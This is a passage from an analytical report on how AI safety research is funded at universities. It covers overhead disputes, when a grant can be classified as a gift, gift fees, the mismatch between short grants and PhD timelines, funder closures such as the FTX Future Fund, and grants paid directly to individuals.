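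In the NIH case, the trial judge found the policy arbitrary and called the listed foundations a "random collection". The appeals court upheld the result in January 2026 on narrower grounds. *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural science associations, reports that the court found the cap violated both a condition Congress had attached to NIH's funding and NIH's own regulations. Neither ground depends on whether 15% is enough to run a laboratory, so the rulings protect negotiated rates without settling the economic argument.

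Congress has also protected the existing overhead rules, according to *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a bill-by-bill summary by APLU, the association of public and land-grant universities. For fiscal 2026, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Energy and Defense must apply negotiated rates as they did in fiscal 2024, and NIH must follow its mid-2017 practice. None of these agencies may spend money on developing a replacement. A separate defence law lets the Secretary of Defense change the system only after developing an alternative with universities and other researchers, and the alternative must lower the rate for every institution it covers.

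In statements that accompanied the spending laws, legislators too said that the present system had "room for improvement", especially in transparency. They wrote that one alternative, the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model, deserved further consideration. Under this model, which a group of research associations had proposed, universities would itemise more of the support that each project uses, instead of recovering nearly all of its cost through one percentage. SRAI's *Hot Issues in Federal Grants Management* (2026), a presentation for research administrators, reports that the associations proposed a two-year transition. Zhang's *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (2026) reports that the White House budget office (OMB) has objected that the model might raise payments to large organisations and leave the system as complicated as before.

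OMB's proposal of 29 May 2026 would not change how overhead rates are negotiated, but it could still reduce the overhead that universities recover. APLU's *Key Issues within OMB Uniform Guidance Revision Proposal* (2026) quotes a clause directing agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates, "all else being equal". The proposal would also stop grants from paying for journal subscriptions and, without special approval, for publication fees. COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), three associations representing research universities, argue that these exclusions would cut overhead payments even without a formal cap.

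In early December 2026, federal agencies still pay negotiated rates. A stopgap law signed on 2 September funds the government at fiscal 2026 levels and blocks OMB's rule until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Stopgap laws normally keep the previous year's conditions in force too. By August, a House committee had approved fiscal 2027 bills that repeat the protection for the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, but the full House had not voted on them. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a biologists' association, warns that some agencies are already writing parts of the rule into their own policies. The administration also still wants lower overhead, and in April it proposed to "continue" the 15% cap at NIH, as Zhang noted.

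### What the dispute means for philanthropic grants

The courts and Congress dealt only with federal money, so any lesson for safety funders is an inference. The most direct lesson is that universities' subsidy of low-overhead grants depends on federal overhead payments, which look less secure than they did in 2024. Negotiated rates did not change in 2025, so a cap has not yet reduced the overhead that universities recover. A finance office that expects such a reduction may still subsidize these grants less before it happens.

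Universities may also have learned that accepting grants with low overhead rates can be used against them. NIH treated their consent to foundation rates as evidence that they could manage on 15%, and each new grant at 10% makes that argument a little easier to repeat. One response would be to set a minimum rate, as Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school did in November 2025. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the NIH dispute, but NIH had listed Harvard as requiring 15% nine months earlier, so the dispute may have had little to do with the decision.

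On the other hand, losing federal grants could make a university more willing to accept low overhead. With empty desks and professors short of money, a safety grant that pays 10% overhead is better than no grant, and the added cost of hosting it is lower because the space already exists. The university might accept more of these grants for a few years while becoming less able to maintain its buildings.

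### Foundations that pay more

Some foundations have moved away from low caps. The MacArthur Foundation raised its rate from 15% to 29% after examining what nonprofits spend on overhead, and the Ford Foundation doubled its rate from 10% to 20%. On a fixed $500,000 grant, a rate of 10% of direct costs leaves about $455,000 for the project, 20% leaves about $417,000, and 29% leaves about $388,000. Higher rates therefore fund less project work per grant but cover more of the grantee's overhead, such as rent and accounting.

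That reasoning is stronger for a small charity than for a rich university. A charity funded by project grants has no tuition or endowment to cover its overhead, so if every funder pays only marginal cost, it eventually closes. The Gates Foundation makes a similar distinction, capping overhead at 10% for universities and 15% for other organisations.

MacArthur's study was also about average costs, but a safety funder needs to know how much a machine learning group adds to a university's costs. The funder could ask a few universities it already funds to itemise the space, staff time and computing support its projects use. If Congress adopted something like the FAIR model, universities would have to produce much of that information anyway.

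## When a grant can be treated as a gift

How much overhead a university charges depends partly on whether it classifies the money as a sponsored award or as a gift. Universities usually charge a smaller fee on gifts than the negotiated rate, and sometimes charge none. If the university agrees to treat a grant as a gift, the funder and the principal investigator (PI) may not need special permission to cap overhead at 10%.

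OpenAI used this route in 2023 for the $10 million programme described in *Superalignment Fast Grants*. It told applicants that its money for universities would generally be what universities call a "gift". It was willing to replace its standard grant agreement with one the university could accept, and it hoped to pay within a month of preliminary approval.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy explicitly presented gifts as a way to meet its cap. Applicants could ask in the proposal for the money to go through the university's gift office. After approving the grant, the funder's staff would work out with the university how to route the money.

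Whether a university can treat a grant as a gift depends on the terms attached to the money. Universities do not accept lower overhead as a reason to call something a gift. Harvard University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Award Policy* (2011, revised 2023) requires staff to classify the money before applying the overhead rules, and the University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) forbids employees to mischaracterize money to avoid indirect costs. The funder's wording doesn't determine the classification either, since foundations call almost all their payments "grants", including many that universities record as gifts.

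### The tests

The University of California defines a gift as a voluntary, charitable contribution from which the funder gets no substantial benefit and over which it keeps no control. Any one of three features automatically makes the money a sponsored award:

- It comes from the US federal government.
- The researchers will test or evaluate the funder's proprietary materials, including software.
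- The funder receives intellectual property rights, or directs how the university manages or disseminates the results.

If none of these applies, staff weigh the remaining terms, and the side with more indicators usually wins. The university's checklist includes these:

| Term | Suggests a gift | Suggests a sponsored award |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Broad research focus | Detailed scope of work |
| Budget | General, and the PI can change it freely | Line items, with the funder's approval for larger changes |
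| Dates | Left to the university | Set by the funder |
| Reports | General account of progress and spending | Detailed scientific and financial reports |
| Later payments | Do not depend on technical reports | Depend on reports or progress |
| Unspent money | Stays with the university | Goes back to the funder |

Harvard is stricter than the University of California. Harvard University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Award Decision Matrix* begins with five questions, which cover deliverables, unspent money, the funder's right to terminate, any benefit to the funder, and the funder's control over the project. A "yes" to any of them makes the money a sponsored award. A "yes" to any of eight further questions, including whether the grant has a specified period of performance, makes a sponsored award likely. A grant with a general budget, brief reports and an end date set by the funder could therefore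 be a gift at the University of California but probably a sponsored award at Harvard.

Stanford gives more weight to the funder's intent. Its *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, last revised in 2022) allows a gift proposal to describe the planned activities, as long as nobody treats the description as a commitment to a specific line of inquiry. If the funder clearly means to make a gift but the agreement reads like a contract, Stanford may work with the funder to adjust the terms and document that intent.

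This suggests that a safety funder can use the gift route honestly by giving up controls it doesn't need, such as approval of budget changes, and letting the university classify the payment based on the terms that remain. Calling the payment a gift while keeping the controls would be the mischaracterization that the University of California forbids.

Some money fits neither category. *Gifts vs. Grants* (Canizares, Nessralla and colleagues, 2017), a briefing for MIT staff, describes a funder that is entitled to regular meetings with researchers and a detailed account of spending. MIT would not call that funder's money a gift, but would charge it the same fees as one because the funder's rights are not economic. AISI describes its alignment money as neither a gift nor a contract. MIT and Harvard can also divide one award into a gift and a sponsored part.

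### Would OpenAI's grants pass?

OpenAI asked grantees for a brief email every quarter and a final write-up, usually the research paper itself. It also expected them to make their results public. Applicants had to submit a budget for each year and a timeline of milestones. OpenAI planned to pay some multi-year grants annually, after a "lightweight review of progress".

The quarterly emails are the easiest term to accept. The University of California, Harvard and Stanford all allow donors to receive general progress reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *Gift vs. Grant* limits reporting on a gift to a brief summary of results or spending, which a short email should satisfy. The final paper is also acceptable at Harvard, which does not count copies of final publications as deliverables. A detailed technical report written for OpenAI would be harder to defend as part of a gift.

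OpenAI's expectation that grantees publish their work doesn't prevent a grant from being treated as a gift at some universities, but it might at others. Harvard and Carnegie Mellon object to funders reviewing or restricting what researchers publish, not to funders expecting publication. But the University of California treats a funder's control over dissemination as decisive, and it considers a required open-source release to be control of the university's intellectual property. If OpenAI's expectation were binding, it could lead the university to classify the whole grant as a sponsored award. This would be odd, since academics would normally publish anyway and OpenAI gets no exclusive benefit. A grant letter could perhaps avoid this by leaving publication to the university's usual practice. A philanthropy that required grantees to release their code would face the same problem.

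Milestones and dates matter less if they are only the applicant's plan. The University of California looks for dates "specified by the Funder", so a PI's own estimate that the work will take two years shouldn't count against treating the grant as a gift. Harvard asks more broadly about a period of performance. Either university would be more likely to treat the grant as a sponsored award if the grant agreement included the milestones as obligations.

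Annual payments after a review are the strongest reason to doubt that OpenAI's money was a gift. The University of California counts payments that depend on progress as a sign of a sponsored award. Harvard is likely to treat a grant as sponsored if the funder must periodically approve specific activities or spending. Even a light review is a reason for doubt if OpenAI can withhold the next year's money.

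OpenAI's prediction that its money would "generally" be a gift therefore seems reasonable for a short grant paid in full at the start, with no binding duty to publish. It seems doubtful for a three-year grant with annual reviews.

Grants from AI companies, unlike those from philanthropies, can also fail to qualify as gifts because the research involves the funder's own products. If OpenAI paid University of California researchers to look for flaws in an unreleased model it supplied, the money would automatically be a sponsored award, because they would be testing the funder's proprietary software. Harvard asks whether the funder benefits economically, for instance through the use of its products, so a grant that had to be spent on OpenAI's models might not count as a gift there either. It is less clear how either university would treat a cash grant that a PI chose to spend on those models.

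Of the grants in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, start-up packages for new academic labs look most like gifts. They can support a professor's research broadly, and Harvard lets a donor direct a gift to one faculty member's work. The call also funded single projects, typically lasting six months to two years, for which applicants submitted a research plan, timeline and budget. These grants are closer to sponsored awards, though Stanford might still accept one as a gift if the research plan were not binding.

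### Gift fees

Nearly all universities seem to take a fee from gifts. In a survey by an association of university business officers, 99% of respondents charged a gift fee and the median was 5%, according to the University of Toledo Foundation's *Foundation News*. The foundation was announcing its own new fee, so it had a reason to emphasize how common fees are. Other universities have added fees recently. The University of Ottawa has taken $4.76 of every $100 since May 2025 (*Gift Administration Fee*), and Longwood University expected to start charging 5% in July 2026 (*What is a gift reinvestment fee?*).

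The 5% median is a poor guide to what a PI will pay because some universities charge more for research gifts. UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006) sets a fee of 5% for most gifts but 10.5% for research gifts. Higher charges appear in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rates and Fees*, Brandeis University's *Gift Overhead Assessment* and, in Canada, the University of Guelph's *Procedures for Gift Research Agreements Indirect Costs of Research*.

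| University | Charge on a research gift | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 8%, as the money is spent | Took effect in September 2005 |
| UC Berkeley | 10.5%, when the gift arrives | Policy revised in 2021 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 12% | 2020 fiscal year, the latest listed |
| MIT | 0%, 10% or the full research rate, depending on the expense | 2017 |
| Brandeis | 20%, as the money is spent | Undated |
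| Guelph | 25% on gifts of $5,000 or more | Undated |

A gift can leave less for research than a sponsored award with a 10% overhead cap. If a funder pays $550,000 as a sponsored award with overhead at 10% of direct costs, $500,000 goes to research. If it gives Berkeley the same amount as a gift, the university charges a $57,750 fee, which leaves $492,250. That fee is 11.7% of the remaining amount, so it would exceed Coefficient Giving's cap if the funder counted it as overhead. Stanford's 8% charge would leave about $509,000.

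Berkeley's department might still prefer the gift, because 7.5 of the 10.5 percentage points go to the unit that administers it.

At MIT, the charge depends on what the gift pays for. In 2017, MIT charged 59% on the salaries of research and administrative staff, the same rate as for sponsored research. It charged 10% on graduate research assistants' stipends and tuition, travel, equipment and most other expenses, and nothing on faculty salaries and postdoctoral fellowships.

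Under those rules, MIT would charge $69,100 in fees on the one-year, $250,000 budget from the first section if it treated the postdoc as staff. As a sponsored award, the same project would have incurred $94,400 at that year's rate. Even the gift fee is far above the $25,000 that a 10% cap allows. If the postdoc held a fellowship instead, the fee would fall to $16,000.

### What the PI gains and gives up

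The clearest benefit of treating a grant as a gift is freedom to change the budget. A PI who planned to pay data labelers can rent processors instead without asking the funder, provided the new expense still serves the purpose of the gift. Changing the purpose is much harder, and at Stanford it usually requires the donor's approval.

PIs also have more flexibility about when they spend a gift. At Harvard, gifts generally have no time limit, and Carnegie Mellon does not expect a PI to need formal permission to spend a gift outside its budget period. A lab with $40,000 of gift money left at the end of a project could use it to support a PhD student until the next grant begins. Under a typical sponsored award, the PI would have to return the money or ask for an extension.

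A gift involves less paperwork because the funder has fewer rights to enforce. Harvard University's *Policy on Distinguishing Gifts vs Sponsored Awards* describes accountability for a gift as "more moral than legal". A funder that wants the power to stop a failing project might reasonably refuse those terms.

A PI who changes universities can lose unspent gift funds. Harvard, for example, does not transfer them to the new institution. Such a rule is a particular risk for new professors, whose start-up packages are among the safety grants most likely to qualify as gifts.

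Gift status also doesn't reduce the university's real overhead. For the earlier project, with $500,000 of direct costs and a modified base of $400,000, Stanford's 54% rate would bring in $216,000. Its gift charge, which applies to every type of expenditure, would bring in $40,000 and leave $176,000 unpaid. A sponsored award with a 10% cap would leave $166,000 unpaid, so the university would be $10,000 worse off with the gift.

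The classification can change who pays for the shortfall. Carnegie Mellon makes its schools cover part of it on non-federal sponsored research, while gifts fall under the separate 12% fee. A dean may therefore have a reason to prefer gifts even when the university as a whole recovers no more money.

The PI can't be sure in advance that a university will treat a grant as a gift. At Harvard, only Alumni and Development Services may formally accept a gift, and the provost and chief financial officer settle disputes that other offices can't resolve. Stanford sends uncertain cases to its research office. Open Philanthropy settled how to route a grant only after approving it, so an applicant could have budgeted for a gift and then learned that the university considered the money a sponsored award. The PI would then need the university to accept the 10% cap. The PI could reduce that risk by asking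 the gift and research offices to review the funder's terms before submitting the proposal.

A gift might also count for less than a grant when an academic seeks promotion, but this is conjecture. The nearest evidence is an accounting rule at MIT, which records research gifts as contributions rather than research revenue. A promotion committee that relied on the research office's totals could overlook such a gift, though the academic could still list it on a CV and explain that the funder chose the project competitively.

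## Short grants and long academic commitments

A grant can also cause trouble by ending too soon. Most AI safety grants last two years or less, but an American PhD takes four to six years, and an assistant professor usually has about six years before the university decides on tenure. A short grant can more easily cover a postdoctoral contract, provided the postdoc can start when the funding begins.

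### Grant lengths compared

Open Philanthropy expected each project in its 2025 technical safety call to last six months to two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds projects of up to two years, or up to one year on its early-career track. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences offered grants lasting one to three years. It set the same limit for grants under $1 million and for grants of $5 million, so a larger grant could pay for a bigger team but not for more than three years of work.

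The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, often supported shorter work. *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday* reproduces part of the fund's application form, which gave the example of spending "a few months" on an open problem in AI alignment. Past grants listed by the ARM Fund, which the same grantmakers set up, include a nine-month stipend for independent research and two years of funding for surveys on AI governance.

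Administrative limits can shorten a grant further. Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024), in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, promised decisions by the end of March 2025. But for a time the fund could not make grants that ran past 31 August, which would have limited new ones to about five months. The managers lifted the restriction a few days before the application deadline.

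| Funder | Length of grant | Renewals needed for a five-year PhD, at the longest length |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | 1 to 3 years | One |
| Open Philanthropy, projects in the 2025 call | 6 months to 2 years | Two |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025 | Up to 2 years | Two |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, early-career track | Up to 1 year | Four |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Often a few months to a year, sometimes 2 years | Two, but usually more |

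An assistant professor who relied on two-year grants would need three of them before the tenure decision. Each new application would be due well before the current grant had produced many papers.

### Hiring on a six-month grant

Suppose a PI advertises for a postdoc on the day the university signs an agreement for a six-month grant, and the project has to begin two weeks later. Advertising, interviews, the candidate's notice period and perhaps a visa take five months. The grant ends six and a half months after signing, so the postdoc works on it for only six weeks.

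At £55,000 a year, the postdoc would cost about £6,900 in those six weeks, out of a salary budget of £27,500. The funder could keep or recover the rest, but the PI would have lost three quarters of the planned research time. The same delay matters much less on a longer grant:

| Length of grant | Time the postdoc works on it | Share of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 months | 25% |
| 1 year | 7.5 months | 63% |
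| 2 years | 19.5 months | 81% |
| 3 years | 31.5 months | 88% |

Few good candidates would move to another city for a job lasting six months or less. A PI who already employs a suitable postdoc can start at once, so short grants with fixed start dates favour established groups over new professors.

A later start date solves most of this problem with little downside for the funder. The Cooperative AI Foundation lets projects begin up to a year after the application deadline. If the PI in the example could delay the start until the postdoc arrived, the grant would pay for six full months of work.

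### Renewals during a PhD

A PhD student whose grant is shorter than the degree can run out of funding before finishing, even with a later start. Suppose a student has a two-year grant and needs two renewals to finish, each with a 70% chance of success. The chance of full funding is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. There is a 30% chance that funding ends after two years and a 21% chance that it ends after four.

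The 70% is invented, but experience at the Long-Term Future Fund suggests it is not absurdly low. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022 because it had less money available. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. A randomly chosen grantee who applied again with an equally good proposal would therefore have had about a 72% chance of meeting it.

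The second renewal may be more likely than the first, because a student who has won one has probably shown good progress. If that raised the chance of the second to 90%, the chance of full funding would be 63%. Shorter grants lower the odds. A five-year PhD funded by one-year grants needs four renewals, and at 70% each the student would have a 24% chance of getting them all.

The student may not have to leave, because many American departments promise to support doctoral students who make good progress, often by paying them to teach. The department then bears the risk. If the student costs $75,000 a year in pay and tuition, as in the earlier examples, and the degree takes five years, the department would pay for 1.1 years on average, or about $83,000. The student also has less time for research while teaching.

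### The Alignment Project's timetable

Applicants raised both problems with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2025, when it was recruiting for the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with other governments, companies and philanthropies. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* originally put the first project meeting within two weeks of signing the funding agreement. AISI planned to notify successful applicants between 5 and 19 November.

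One applicant objected that this left no time to recruit researchers, and that any delay would use up part of the grant. Another asked whether to budget for postdocs at all or request money mainly for the PI's own time. Others asked whether new faculty still hiring could start later, and whether a grant could pay for a PhD scholarship that outlasted the project.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its answers on 13 August 2025, in the second version of *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*. Applicants could build recruitment time into their timelines, and AISI would not reject a strong proposal solely because it needed to hire. AISI preferred a two-week start but did not require it, and new faculty could start later if they explained the need in the application. AISI had no preference about whether a budget paid for postdocs or the principal investigator.

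The grant was less flexible about PhD students. It could pay for a student's work during the project but was "not intended to cover a full four-year PhD". The answers therefore largely resolved the hiring problem but left the university to deal with the renewal problem.

AISI also revised its guidance, but not consistently. In the timetable of the later version, the first meeting was to take place "ideally" within two weeks of signing, while a later page still expected the project to begin within two weeks. Applicants would have had more difficulty working out how long a project could be:

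| AISI document | Project length |
|---|---|
| Clarification questions, 30 July 2025 | 4 to 6 months recommended, longer case by case |
| Clarification questions, 13 August 2025 | 4 to 6 months if AISI funds the project directly, 6 to 24 months in general |
| Cost guidance | 4 to 6 months only |
| Application web page | Usually 6 to 24 months, with a default of 1 year |

The July answer made four to six months the norm for everyone. The August answer limited that recommendation to projects that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funded itself, which explains part of the inconsistency. But applicants used one portal for the whole coalition, so a PI could have drafted a budget without knowing which recommendation would apply. AISI's web page *How to apply* gave a default of one year without distinguishing between funders.

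The mismatch between short grants and long academic commitments affected what a PI could put in the budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* ruled out capital spending for long-term use because projects would last only four to six months. A PI planning a two-year project could reasonably have wondered whether a large server was allowed. AISI also refused to pay for training and development because teams should already have the skills they needed. That condition is reasonable for a six-month project with experienced staff, but less suited to PhD students, who are still in training.

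Two other rules are awkward for academics without permanent jobs. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host institution for the whole grant, so a postdoc with ten months left could not lead a one-year project without a contract extension. AISI also ends the agreement if the lead applicant moves to another university, whereas UKRI allows transfers if everyone agrees.

AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the university has spent the money, and only if the project has submitted reports on its milestones. In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance. Suppose a project spends £10,000 a month on a postdoc and cloud computing. If a late milestone delays payment by three months, the university has to cover £30,000 of spending itself until AISI pays. Most universities can manage that, but a cautious finance office might ask the PI's department to guarantee the money.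 AISI advised applicants to discuss the terms with their finance teams.

Paying in arrears helps a government because it does not have to recover money for a postdoc who never starts. The UK AI Security Institute set the same payment terms and two-week start for its smaller Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants* page.

### When a funder stops

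A renewal also depends on whether the funder is still making grants. If a student's work has an 80% chance of satisfying the funder, and the funder has a 90% chance of still running the programme, the chance of renewal is 72%. A funder can also fail before it has paid for the first year.

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Its staff resigned that November as FTX collapsed. They wrote in a letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), that the fund would be unable to honour "many committed grants".

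*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) gives a total of more than $13 million for university-linked projects, calculated from the fund's announcements. At least 20 researchers at universities such as Cornell, Princeton and Cambridge had grants of over $100,000 each. The fund supported a wide range of work on humanity's long-term prospects, so not all of this money was for AI safety research.

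Korbinian Kettnaker had just begun what he expected to be a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. The fund had awarded him $158,000 to cover annual fees of about £27,000 and an annual stipend of £18,000, but had not yet paid it. His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other money. He found none and left the next day, after asking the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year. Even if paid, the grant would have covered only about 2.8 years of those costs at the April 2023 exchange rate.

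Researchers who had already received their grants risked having to return them. Under US bankruptcy law, a court could order recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, a period that began in mid-August 2022. FTX had two years from the filing to bring such claims. About a dozen recipients had contacted the lawyer Mark Felger, who told Reuters in April 2023 that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. Some recipients were trying to return the money anyway. Early payment would have protected Kettnaker from losing his place, but he might then have had to worry about repaying money he had already spent on fees.

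Replacement funding was also hard to find at the time. Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The fund had raised its standard for grants, and it temporarily put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of those that still met it. They attributed the higher standard to a general fall in funding for the field, and FTX's collapse was very probably part of the reason. A PI with grants from two safety funders is therefore less protected than it seems, because both may run short of money at once.

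Funders can also close programmes in an orderly way. In early 2026, Coefficient Giving was planning to spend $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, in grants of six months to two years. Applications were due on 6 February. On 25 February, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds. The applicants lost much less than Kettnaker did because they had no award to rely on, but existing grantees could no longer count on the fund for renewals.

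The Long-Term Future Fund closed later in 2026, after its managers decided to step back. One of them explained in *Closing the LTFF* that they had more valuable uses for their time, and that some of their favourite grants were legally complex for the charity hosting the fund. They arranged to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through a new joint funding round called Lightcone Commons. They also transferred nearly all the open applications to that round, with the applicants' agreement. The rest of the money went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

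The UK AI Security Institute has also changed its plans. It first expected to reopen applications to the Alignment Project in summer 2026 (*Our priority research areas*). It now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). A PI whose one-year project began in early 2026 will soon need another source of funding.

### Why funders prefer short grants

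One good reason for funders to keep grants short is the speed of AI progress. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wanted to prepare for the chance that AI could automate most knowledge workers' tasks "in just a few years". A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 will probably finish around 2032. A funder that takes such forecasts seriously may doubt that a research plan written now will still be worth following then.

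But this is mainly a reason to let researchers change their plans. A PI who can choose new questions during a five-year grant can adapt to the field without putting a student's income at risk every year. The case for short grants is stronger if the funder might want to move its money out of universities altogether, because a long commitment would prevent that.

Short grants also let funders test people who have no track record. In *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), a public question-and-answer session, the fund's managers said they were willing to support projects that would probably fail but did not want to renew ones that were clearly failing, so they tended to set a higher standard for renewals. Funded work could also give a promising but unproven researcher something to show an employer.

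Suppose a funder supports ten newcomers at $100,000 a year, and three of them do work worth continuing. Two-year grants for all ten would cost $2 million. One-year grants, with one-year renewals for the best three, would cost $1.3 million, leaving $700,000 to test seven more people for a year. This works if a year is long enough to judge someone. It often isn't for an American PhD student, who may spend much of the first year taking courses. Established professors need this test less, since the funder can read their earlier papers.

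A smaller commitment is also easier to approve quickly. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer a 300-word expression of interest within two weeks and to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. For small grants, it expected to need only the written information and a short video call. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days.

The Transformative AI Fund's organisers make a similar case for speed in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, warning that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose safer options, such as a PhD. This concern is sensible for people who would have to leave a job to start a project. But a professor already has a salary, and gains little from a decision in one month if hiring then takes five.

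Some funders cannot promise money for several years. The Long-Term Future Fund had about $993,000 in reserve in July 2023, after spending roughly $1 million a month that spring. It could not responsibly have guaranteed many PhD students a fifth year of funding. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences have much more money, so their short grants are more clearly a choice.

### Start-up packages, longer awards and fellowships

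Funders have made several changes that suit universities better. The most useful for a new professor is the start-up package, which pays to establish a laboratory and hire its first students. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered these packages to new faculty members and people still looking for faculty jobs. Candidates could apply even if they were also considering industry.

The call, which closed in 2025, gave a standard length for single projects but not for start-up packages. Two PhD students at $75,000 a year each would cost $750,000 over five years, or $825,000 with 10% overhead. That was well within the call's usual range of $50,000 to $5 million, so a package could in principle have supported both students to the end of their degrees.

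The Long-Term Future Fund had done something similar on a smaller scale. It recommended $200,000 in start-up funds for computing at David Krueger's deep learning and alignment group at Cambridge, according to the ARM Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is less likely to support a whole PhD. Its grants are typically below $150,000, which would pay for the student in the example for less than two years after any university overhead, and it expects grants above $300,000 to be rare.

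Schmidt Sciences' three-year awards are the longest in the comparison. They can pay for a full postdoctoral contract even if hiring takes five months, or for three years of a five-year PhD. A British PhD of three and a half years would need only six more months of support, which a department could more easily provide.

A PhD fellowship can fund the student instead of the project. The Cooperative AI Foundation runs one separately from its research grants, and Coefficient Giving was advertising fellowships and scholarships in 2026. A fellowship solves the renewal problem only if it lasts as long as the degree. OpenAI's 2023 fellowship for graduate students was worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs, but lasted one year.

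A PI can also reduce the risk by matching each funding source to a suitable expense. If the department or a longer government grant guarantees a student's pay, a one-year safety grant can cover computing, travel and perhaps a postdoc who is already in the group. The student can then work on the safety project without having to leave if the funder doesn't renew the grant.

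## Grants to researchers, universities and outside organisations

Some funders pay the researcher personally instead of the university, or pay an outside organisation that hires people and buys equipment for the research group. This can remove the overhead charge and much of the delay, but someone other than the university then has to act as the employer, deal with tax and own anything bought with the grant.

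| | Grant to the researcher | Grant to the university | Grant to an outside organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The researcher | An authorised university official | An officer of the organisation |
| Who employs staff | The researcher, who has no employer for the project and must hire any helpers personally | The university | The organisation, which may use contractors instead |
| Who handles tax and benefits | The researcher | The university | The organisation for its employees; contractors for themselves |
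| Who owns equipment | Usually the researcher | Usually the university | Usually the organisation, unless it gives the equipment away |
| What happens if the researcher moves | The money normally moves too | The university, and often the funder, must agree to a transfer | The work can continue if the organisation still supports the researcher |

These are the usual arrangements, and a grant agreement can change most of them. Suppose a PI has a one-year grant for a software engineer and a $10,000 workstation, and moves to another university after six months. If the first university received the money, it employs the engineer and owns the workstation, so the PI needs its permission to take the workstation or the remaining funds. A PI who received the money personally can take the workstation and keep employing the engineer, but has had to run a payroll for six months. If an outside organisation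 received the money, the engineer can stay on the same contract and keep working for the PI from anywhere.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

Many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants went to individuals. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported in *April 2023* (2023) that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. It made about 20 grants a month, averaging $37,000 each, with a median response time of 29 days. The fund knew of no other funder with similar aims that had made as many small grants in the year to March 2023.

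From May 2023 to March 2024, the fund accepted only 19.3% of applications, down from 37.4%. It made 141 grants worth $5.36 million, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024), and the average grant barely changed, at $38,000. These are the fund's latest full figures. From 2017 to 2026, it made more than 820 grants in total, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

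The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* cites grants to individuals as an example of the legally complex grants that took up too much of its host charity's time. Individuals can still apply to Lightcone Commons, the new joint funding round, which expects to give out $15–25 million in its first round. They can also apply at any time to the Transformative AI Fund, which makes small grants to individuals.

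The Long-Term Future Fund's managers commonly offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry. Someone who could earn $150,000 would get $105,000, but with no health insurance or office. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought self-employed people should be paid 20–40% more than employees to cover such costs. On his figures, a $105,000 grant is worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500.

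### Students

A personal grant suits a student because the university bills the student directly for tuition. The student can pay with the grant, and the university does not have to accept the funder's terms or a lower overhead rate. In the United States, scholarship money that a degree student spends on tuition is generally tax-free, though money for living costs is not.

Personal grants also help students who miss university funding deadlines. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, applied for a three-year PhD at Cambridge after the standard funding deadline had passed. The Long-Term Future Fund offered him up to $150,000 for tuition and living costs so that he could start without waiting a year (*November 2020*, 2020). He was to return some of the money if his other applications succeeded.

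Amon Elders faced a shortage of PhD funding for foreign students in Britain after Brexit. The Long-Term Future Fund awarded him $250,000 for a computer science PhD with a focus on AI safety. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who evaluated the application, explained in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report that he was often reluctant to fund PhDs. Strong candidates can usually get money from a university, a government or an adviser's grant, so a disproportionate share of a small fund's applicants have been turned down elsewhere. Gleave was less worried about this with Elders, who was ineligible for most of the alternatives and eventually received five PhD offers.

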